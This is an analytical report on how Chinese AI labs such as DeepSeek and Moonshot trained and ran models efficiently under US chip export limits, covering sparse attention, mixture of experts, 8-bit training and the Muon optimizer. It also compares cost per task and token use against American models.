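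Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips that never enter China. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance got access to Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, by renting computing power from a company based in Malaysia. According to Asia Times' *US-China economic rivalry transforming into a battle for leverage*, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have reportedly used similar chips through data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and Japan. An estimate based only on chips inside China would miss this computing power, though Azhar and Petrovic include data centres in Malaysia and Singapore in their account of China's compute.

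Washington has tightened some of its export rules and loosened others. In January 2026 it began to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful version of the H100, case by case. China's own policy also contributed to the shortage. About ten Chinese companies got approval to buy the H200, but by June none had received any because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases to support domestic chipmakers, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

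Three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress calculated that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. If Washington let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip based on its Blackwell design, the ratio would fall below four. These ratios compare the compute each country would add in a year, so they can differ sharply from the eight-to-one gap in what the countries already have.

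On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to limit Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s, while a site like Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million.

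The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. Data centres that already rent significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested. The rule took effect after Chinese labs had released Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it did not limit the compute they could rent to train those models.

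## What did Chinese labs do to train and run models more cheaply?

Chinese labs found several ways to get more out of scarce chips, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published most of the details. The largest savings come when models process long texts. Training also costs much less than it did with older designs, though mainly because of a method Google researchers developed.

### Using a small part of the model for each token

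A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's parameters. In a dense model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward network into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

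DeepSeek describes its mixture-of-experts design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each token, a small router scores how well each expert matches the token, picks the eight best and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token.

This saves compute in both training and use, because the amount of arithmetic for each token depends on how many parameters are active. It doesn't save memory, since the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in case the next token needs different experts.

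The router can also send too many tokens to a few experts, so that some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Labs usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count. DeepSeek found that this gave better results than the penalty alone.

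DeepSeek has since made its models even sparser. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### Storing less about earlier tokens

Attention computes a key and a value for every token. The key works like a label for the information in the value. The model also computes a query for each new token and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the model mixes in. Attention does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

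Recomputing the old keys and values for each new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in memory called the KV cache. For Llama-3-70B, a model from the American company Meta, a cache with separate keys and values for every head would need about 336 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). That is more than four times the memory of an H100. Llama reduces this to 42 gigabytes by sharing keys and values within groups of heads.

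DeepSeek introduced a different solution, multi-head latent attention (MLA), with its V2 model in May 2024. MLA multiplies a token's internal representation $h_t$ by a matrix to get a much shorter vector $c_t$. It stores that vector and derives the keys and values for all the heads from it:

$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{K} c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{V} c_t$$

The cache also holds a small extra key that records the token's position. This design cut V2's cache by more than 93% and improved the model's quality, according to Azhar and Petrovic's essay in Huxiu. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek reports in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). For a text of 128,000 tokens, that comes to about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama.

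Llama-3-70B needs 4,096 bytes per token in each layer and V3 needs 1,152, so Meta's method takes about 3.6 times as much memory. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) gives a similar figure of 4.5 times for the saving from MLA in another Chinese model, Ring-2.5-1T. The saving is much larger, at 57 times per layer, if V3 is compared with a version of itself that stores separate keys and values for every head, but Llama doesn't store those either.

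MLA mainly makes models cheaper to run. Chips often spend more time fetching the cache than doing arithmetic, and a smaller cache lets each chip serve more users. But a new token still has to attend to every earlier one.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Chips multiply numbers faster when the numbers are stored in fewer bits. DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit numbers for most of its matrix multiplications, where 16 bits had been usual. Training still takes the same number of operations, but in theory these multiplications run twice as fast. The shorter numbers also take up less memory.

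An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If one number in a group is very large, the software has to stretch the scale to fit it, and the small numbers all round to nearly the same value. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to each group of 128 activations (the numbers passing through the model) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an outlier affects the precision of only its own group.

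DeepSeek also found that its Nvidia H800 chips lost precision when they added up long series of products. In one test the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They kept attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits.

To check the effect on quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens in both formats. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by less than 0.25% between the formats. DeepSeek considers that within the normal randomness of training.

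The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. The slower connections particularly affect mixture-of-experts models, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. When DeepSeek trained V3, moving data took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that moves the data for one batch while the chips work on another, which avoids most of the delay. For V4, it developed a finer-grained method that made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as they did with strong alternative methods on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

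### Skipping most of the earlier tokens

When Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had made attention cheaper by an order of magnitude, his description fitted DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) best. DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small, cheap selector, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, scores every earlier token $s$ for its relevance to the new token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

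Here $j$ runs over the indexer's few heads, $q$ and $k$ are simplified queries and keys, $w$ is the weight of each head, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

When a new token follows 128,000 others, ordinary attention compares it with all of them. DSA makes 2,048 full comparisons, about 62 times fewer. The reduction is about tenfold at 20,000 tokens and twofold at 4,000, and there is none below 2,048. Burke's figure is therefore realistic for long documents and long coding-agent sessions, but not for a short chat.

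Even the figure of 62 overstates the total saving. The indexer still scans all 128,000 tokens, although with fewer heads and 8-bit numbers. Early tokens also have few predecessors to skip, so DSA makes about 30 times fewer full comparisons when averaged over all 128,000 positions.

DeepSeek built V3.2 from an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze that model's parameters and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the pattern of full attention. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as in V3's original pretraining. DeepSeek used this extra training compute to get a model that was cheaper to run.

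DSA would have saved little of V3's original training compute, because 96% of the chip time went to pretraining, before DeepSeek extended the model's texts to 32,000 tokens. DSA is more useful in reinforcement learning, where a model writes long reasoning traces. DeepSeek used it there for V3.2, and spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. In V3, the stages after pretraining and context extension took 0.2% of the chip-hours, so efficient attention now matters more to training than it did in 2024.

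The evidence only partly supports Burke's view that selecting the most relevant tokens also improves results. DeepSeek compared V3.1-Terminus with an experimental V3.2 that had the same post-training but used DSA. The two performed similarly on standard tests and had close ratings on Arena. On an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the DSA model scored four points higher. DSA seems to reduce quality little, if at all, and may help slightly with long texts.

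V4 combines selection with compression. In some layers, the model merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then selects the most relevant merged entries. In other layers, it merges many more tokens at a time and attends to all the merged entries. A short window of recent tokens stays uncompressed. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that merge every 128 tokens into one. For a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 merged entries.

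With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 needs to produce a token and 10% of the cache, by DeepSeek's estimate. The savings shrink on shorter texts, so this is close to the best case for V4. V4-Flash's base model also beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests, but DeepSeek had also changed the training data and the optimizer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the new attention mechanism's effect on quality.

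### Replacing attention in most layers

Moonshot took a more radical approach. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replaced ordinary attention in three of every four layers with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA has no growing cache. It summarises everything so far in a table of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token:

$$\tilde S = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S + \beta_t\,k_t\left(v_t - \tilde S^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top}$$

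The first step fades each row of the old state $S_{t-1}$ at its own rate, set by $\alpha_t$, so that some information lasts longer than the rest. The second step looks up the value that the faded state gives for the new key $k_t$, subtracts it from the actual value $v_t$, and writes the difference, scaled by $\beta_t$, into the state. If the faded state already gives the right value, this step changes nothing.

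KDA uses the same amount of computation to process each token, however long the text is. But its fixed-size state can't preserve every detail of a long text, so Moonshot kept full attention in every fourth layer. It found that this ratio gave the best balance between quality and efficiency, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). Only those layers have a cache that grows with the text, so the model needs about 75% less cache for a long text.

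The gain in speed again depends on length. Moonshot measured about the same speed as full attention at 4,000 tokens, four times the speed at 128,000 and 6.3 times at a million. Zhang and colleagues also report that the hybrid model outperformed full attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper from another lab, describes replacing Gated DeltaNet, a similar method used in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points and scores on a broad knowledge test by 5. This shows that KDA improves on an older method of the same kind, but not that it beats full attention.

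Moonshot's experimental model had 48 billion parameters. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, is essentially a scaled-up version of that model. KDA fills 69 of K3's 93 layers.

### A more efficient optimizer

After each batch of training text, an algorithm called the optimizer calculates how to adjust the parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon, which the US-based researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole.

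The raw adjustment to a matrix tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in all the others. Mathematically, it can be written as $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each direction. Muon replaces it with

$$O = UV^{\top}$$

which gives every direction the same strength, so that a few of them don't dominate what the model learns. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

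Muon worked well on small models, but Moonshot found that its advantage faded on larger ones, partly because some parameters grew too large. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step and scaling the updates to each matrix according to its shape. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW's results using about 52% of the training compute that AdamW needed.

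Other studies measured savings that were about the same or much smaller. *Muon* (2025), a separate study of models that combine MLA with a mixture of experts, found that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed only 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. These results are for pretraining. The evidence for later stages is mixed, according to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

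At the top of this range, Muon halves the compute needed for a training run. That is valuable to a lab that spends millions on each run, but it makes up for only a small part of an eightfold compute shortage.

### What did the $5.6 million pay for?

The best-known evidence of Chinese efficiency is a table of training costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek added up the hours its chips spent on each stage and assumed that each chip rented for $2 an hour.

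| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (SFT and RL) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the total corresponds to about 57 days. According to the report, the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". The US agencies claim that training on American models' outputs let DeepSeek understate its costs, Osmonbekov reports. If DeepSeek did train on those outputs, the $5.6 million excludes what it paid for them and the far larger sum that American labs spent on the models that produced them.

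DeepSeek disclosed that its cost figure left out research, and it would have left that out even if it had never used an American model. The figure omits the cost of distilled data only if DeepSeek used such data, which has to be judged from the evidence of copying. Neither omission is a reason to doubt the number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

Those can be checked with a standard rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments:

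$$6 \times 37\ \text{billion} \times 14.8\ \text{trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Doing this in 2.664 million chip-hours required each H800 to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of its maximum speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its maximum with 8-bit numbers, so the claim doesn't depend on extraordinary performance. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

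Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, is a good American comparison because Meta published its size and how much data it was trained on. It is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, more than 11 times as many as for V3. Yet V3 did better than Llama and other open models on most of DeepSeek's tests.

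Almost all of this difference comes from the number of active parameters, since the two companies trained their models on similar amounts of text. Meta chose a dense design, although it could have used a mixture of experts. The comparison therefore shows how much a mixture of experts can save, but not that DeepSeek was 11 times as efficient as American labs in general.

Low-cost training runs aren't unique to China. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model that came out after DeepSeek's V3, has 120 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion per token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it in 2.1 million H100 hours. That is fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek needed for V3, though gpt-oss is a much smaller model and was trained on a somewhat better chip.

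DeepSeek's newer models suggest slower improvement than the comparison with Llama does. By the same rule, V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, a quarter fewer than V3, and its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, three times as many as V3. DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to train a bigger model on more text, as a lab with plenty of chips would.

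### Is this a Chinese advantage?

Many of the basic ideas came from the United States. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the attention-based design behind all these models and developed the modern mixture of experts. Google researchers also proposed sharing keys and values between attention heads, which DSA relies on. DeepSeek and Moonshot improved these ideas and made them work at a very large scale, which is often the hard part.

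Chinese labs have continued to use American ideas. Kimi K3 compresses its experts in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka. For V4, DeepSeek adopted a technique, used earlier in OpenAI's gpt-oss, that lets an attention head give almost no weight to any earlier token.

The leading American labs don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are less efficient. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank UBS that some Chinese mixture-of-experts models activate up to about 10% of their parameters for each task, while some American ones activate 15% to 30%. But OpenAI's gpt-oss activates about 4%, less than DeepSeek's V3. UBS also estimates that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, though that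 ratio is hard to check without the American labs' own figures.

In another estimate, published in Huxiu, Azhar and Petrovic calculate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws would predict. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. With training compute at roughly the American level of mid-2023, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind, but they trailed by months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency.

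The estimate of a four-to-sevenfold gain uses a baseline in which training efficiency stays roughly constant over time. American labs also found better methods after 2023, so much of the gain could be progress that both countries made. The rest could include distillation, or compute that the estimate missed. The estimate shows that Chinese labs in 2025 were more efficient than the scaling laws predict, but not that they were four to seven times as efficient as their American rivals.

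In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening, and gave open models' continued reliance on ordinary attention as one of three reasons. This counts against Burke's claim that Chinese labs found the efficient method first. DeepSeek had a reason to stress the problem because it was presenting its own solution, but it is unlikely to have called this a weakness of open models if it thought they were well ahead.

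There is still a good argument that scarcity changed what Chinese labs were willing to try. Redesigning attention is risky because a failure at full scale wastes an expensive training run. A lab short of chips has more to gain from that risk than one that can keep a proven design and buy more hardware. DeepSeek's work on slow connections between H800s responded directly to restricted hardware. Moonshot went from a 48-billion-parameter experiment to a 2.8-trillion-parameter flagship in under a year, and used an unusual design in most of the flagship's layers. According to Huxiu, several Chinese labs adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%, which suggests they look for large gains instead of many small ones.

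The main weakness of this argument is that American labs have similar incentives. They are short of compute too, and they serve so many users that even a small saving per token is worth a great deal. Scarcity probably made Chinese labs try harder, but no one has shown that it made them more efficient than American labs, whose methods are secret.

The stronger part of the case is that Chinese labs learn quickly from one another. Most of them publish their methods and release their models, and researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Azhar and Petrovic write that MLA spread from DeepSeek to Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.AI's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling-2.5 within about a year. All three labs did adopt it, but GLM-5 took longer than that, coming out 21 months after DeepSeek V2 introduced MLA.

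DeepSeek in turn drew on Moonshot's work, using Muon for V4 and following Moonshot's method for adjusting the size of Muon's updates. Z.AI used Muon to pretrain both GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, according to PyTorch. In November 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept all 69 KDA layers and replaced the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA with MLA and DSA, as Raschka describes, and also uses DeepSeek's method of passing information between layers.

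This kind of sharing lets a small lab build on experiments it couldn't afford to run. If Moonshot has already tested KDA at a large scale, Z.AI can adopt it without repeating most of the failed experiments that came first. China's limited research compute therefore goes further than it would if every lab worked in secret, which helps explain how several Chinese companies kept pace at once.

But American labs can also borrow DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods and combine them with their own unpublished discoveries. Open publication therefore helps Chinese labs keep up, but makes them unlikely to hold a lasting lead in efficiency. Moonshot released a model with DSA more than a year after DeepSeek first used it, and an American lab could have adopted DSA sooner without telling anyone.

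## Do Chinese models do more with fewer tokens and less money?

Chinese models usually cost much less per token than American ones, but they tend to need more tokens than OpenAI's models for the same work. For much of 2026 they were still cheaper per task, though by less than the difference in token prices. By November several American models offered better value.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a result

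What a customer pays for a finished piece of work depends on three numbers:

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which doubles the cost of each success. Companies charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output often costs four or five times as much. Many companies also discount input that the model has read before by 90% or more. That discount matters for coding agents, which reread the same files and instructions at every step, as Franzen (2026) explains in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

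PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, uses the same formula but warns that it makes unreliable models look too cheap. A model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so extra attempts help less than the formula assumes. But PitchBook overstates the problem in its example, where a model at a quarter of the price loses its advantage if it needs three attempts. Three attempts would cost only three-quarters as much as one attempt with the more expensive model.

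Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tasks and calculates the average cost per task, whether or not the model solves it. The table shows results from autumn 2026, all on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese models' figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, and the costs for OpenAI's models from *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The cost for Claude follows from a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* ("Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 2.8 times less per task than Opus 5.5").

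| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task attempted | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | about $5.90 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $2.11 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.26 | 45 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same list prices as GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Yet a task costs 2.9 times as much with Kimi as with Sol. OpenAI's larger discount for repeated input probably explains a little of this difference, and Kimi's heavier token use most of the rest. A task costs 2.8 times as much with Claude as with Kimi, although Claude's list prices are only twice as high.

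DeepSeek's tokens are about seven to eight times cheaper than Sol's, but an attempt at a task is only 2.8 times cheaper. The success rate can use up the rest of the saving. On a test of scientific research tasks, DeepSeek's model succeeded 13% of the time and Sol 58%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If attempts at those tasks cost the same as the averages in the table, a solved task would cost

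$$\frac{\$0.26}{0.13} = \$2.00 \text{ with DeepSeek} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\$0.72}{0.58} \approx \$1.24 \text{ with Sol.}$$

On easy tasks that both models nearly always solve, DeepSeek would keep almost all of its 2.8-fold advantage. Artificial Analysis used DeepSeek's peak prices, but Franzen reports that the company charges half as much off-peak. At the lower rate, a solved science task would cost $1.00 with DeepSeek, less than with Sol.

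### Which models use the most tokens?

The "fewer tokens" claim appears in Fortune's headline and a subheading, but the article contains no token counts. The closest it comes is Burke's remark, reported by Osmonbekov, that American frontier labs can be "token hogs" because they design their systems to be exploratory. The attention methods Burke praised reduce the arithmetic for each token, not the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

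Measurements from 2025 suggested that Chinese models were less efficient than American ones. In August, Nous Research, an American company that trains open models, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones on the same questions. In September, CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 tests.

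OpenAI's models still used fewer tokens in 2026. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, generated 42 million output tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' index (*GPT-6 Astra (max)*). Z.AI's model generated 150 million (*GLM-5.3-Flash*) and DeepSeek's 210 million (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*). In July, Artificial Analysis found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 generated 132 million. These runs used almost identical versions of the index, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the four.

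Burke's description fits Anthropic better. In coding tests, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as OpenAI's previous flagship and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured. American labs therefore differ from each other in token use about as much as OpenAI differs from the Chinese labs.

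Chinese labs haven't moved steadily towards shorter answers either. Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6 while scoring 13 points higher. But GLM-5.2 used 43,000 tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1, according to Artificial Analysis figures quoted by Willison.

Token use also depends partly on the effort setting, which many models let the customer choose. More effort means a longer reasoning trace. On the newest version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort for $0.98 a task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. Most published token counts are for the highest setting, where labs try to get the best score and have little reason to save tokens.

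Kimi K3's cost advantage can disappear on long jobs. On the general index, it cost about half as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8. But on a private test of office work, in which models produce spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files, it cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the higher cost to the model's token price, its 120,000 output tokens per task and its 83 turns (the separate steps in which an agent acts and reads the result). Claude Fable 5 took 67 turns and GPT-5.6 Sol took 50. However, Kimi K3 ranked second on this test, behind Fable 5.

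### Who is cheapest?

The answer changed several times in 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 matched GLM-5.2's score in mid-July for $0.21 and $0.26 per task. A week earlier, GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at that level, at $0.32.

Chinese labs then took a large lead on cost. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored only one point less than those three models and cost about 3 cents per task. In August, Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 at 9 cents per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the same version of the index in September, at $1.67 per task. GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 3.6 times as many tokens as Astra but cost about 19 times less, because its output tokens were a hundred times cheaper. This is good evidence for Kanitkar's point about cost, but it contradicts the headline's "fewer tokens".

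American companies responded with cheaper models. OpenAI halved the price of its mid-range Sol model in September, and a week later released GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost 64% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol had. By 17 November no Chinese model was on the cost frontier in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model is on this frontier if every higher-scoring model costs more. Most of the models on it were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's. On the equivalent frontier for output tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model that wasn't OpenAI's.

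Google had no model on either frontier. Its Gemini 4 Neon, released the next day, cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis.

Part of the change in November came from a harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, introduced in late October, which put 60% of the weight on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 45 to 32, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The two Chinese models' prices per token had not risen, but their value for money had fallen relative to their rivals'. A company with easier tasks might still find DeepSeek the best buy.

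### How good is the Larridin figure?

Kanitkar's figure of 75% of engineering tasks at a fifth of the cost comes from Larridin's own tracking, but Osmonbekov doesn't say how many companies or tasks it covers, what counts as "reasonably well" or which American models were compared. The figure is an informed observation from someone with useful data, but others can't check it.

How much a Chinese model saves depends on which American model it replaces. In July, GLM-5.2 cost 18% as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' index, which is close to Kanitkar's figure of a fifth. It cost 31% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Luna. A customer who had been using Claude for everything could have saved what Kanitkar describes, but might have saved more by switching to a cheaper OpenAI model.

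The 75% also depends on which tasks Chinese models get. In ordinary business use, employees and managers choose the tasks, and they may already send the hard ones elsewhere. DoorDash's technology chief, for example, told Fortune (2026) that the delivery company gives Kimi "lower-level work". If Larridin's customers do the same, Chinese models would succeed less often on a random sample of engineering tasks.

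Larridin also has a commercial interest in emphasising large differences in value, because its measuring tools are worth more to customers who believe they are overpaying for some tasks. This doesn't give it a reason to favour Chinese models in particular.

Even if the figure is accurate, it implies a saving of less than 80%. Suppose every task costs $1 with an American model. A company that tries a Chinese model first pays 20 cents per task, plus $1 to redo each one that fails. If a quarter fail, the average is 45 cents per task, a saving of 55% before the cost of detecting the failures. Similarly, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM.

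Popularity isn't a good measure of efficiency either. In one week in July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But a model that writes three times as many tokens for a task counts three times as much in that figure.

### Why are Chinese models cheap?

A price includes the seller's margin as well as the running cost, so estimating Chinese labs' costs from their prices requires their gross margins, the share of revenue left after paying to run the service but before paying for research and training. According to Li, the investment bank UBS estimates that Chinese companies have gross margins of 20% to 40% while charging 10% to 20% of foreign prices. Other figures are higher. In an essay in Huxiu, Azhar and Petrovic give 50% for Z.AI's GLM-5, which is the company's own claim, and 70% for MiniMax, though they don't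 know whether the 70% applies to all of its business. A report by 华尔街见闻, *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* ("DeepSeek V4-Flash has the world's lowest running cost, 1/105 of Claude Fable 5's"), cites unnamed sources who put DeepSeek's gross margin above 50%.

If these figures are roughly right, Chinese labs aren't selling below running cost, so their models are cheap to run. Subsidies could still cover some of their research, or lower their bills for electricity and data centres. UBS lists cheaper power and buildings among the causes of the low prices. It also estimates that leading Chinese providers keep their chips busy more than 70% of the time, compared with 40% to 50% across the industry. That would be a gain in scheduling efficiency and wouldn't improve the models themselves.

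A price ratio can still greatly exaggerate the difference in running costs. For example, if a Chinese model sells for 15% of an American model's price with a 30% margin, running it costs 10.5% of the American price. If the American company has a 60% margin, running its model costs 40% of that price. The American model would then cost 6.7 times as much to buy but only 3.8 times as much to run.

Open weights push prices down further, because a model's developer has to compete with everyone else who runs it. The price tracker ModelIndex listed 31 companies offering DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). One charged $0.30 for a million output tokens, another $0.42 and a third $1.00, while DeepSeek charged $0.60 or $1.20 depending on the hour. They all sold the same model, though perhaps at different speeds or numerical precision.

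Companies also change their prices for reasons that outsiders can't see. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, then $15 for K3 and $10 for K3.1 Pro. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6, which accounts for some of the increase. But K3.1 Pro is as large as K3 and costs a third less. Moonshot may have become more efficient, accepted a smaller margin or both.

### Does cheap running help a lab catch up?

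It can, mainly by allowing more attempts in reinforcement learning. The number a lab can run is roughly

$$\text{attempts} = \frac{\text{compute available}}{\text{compute per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}$$

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. Based on that difference alone, Flash can make about three times as many training attempts of the same length on the same chips. The advantage disappears if its attempts are three times as long. The high token counts of Chinese models therefore affect training as well as customers' bills, although longer attempts may also be more likely to succeed, which would help the model learn more from each one.

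Models that need less compute to run also free chips from serving customers. Chinese labs told Azhar and Petrovic that a lack of compute meant they ran fewer experiments and built smaller models. Suppose a lab uses half its compute for customers and finds a way to serve them with half as much. Its research compute rises by 50%, and by the rough square-root rule from Parrack's estimate, its research goes about 22% faster. That gain is useful but small compared with an eightfold shortage. It also depends on the lab not using the spare chips to serve more people, and Li notes that lower prices can increase demand.

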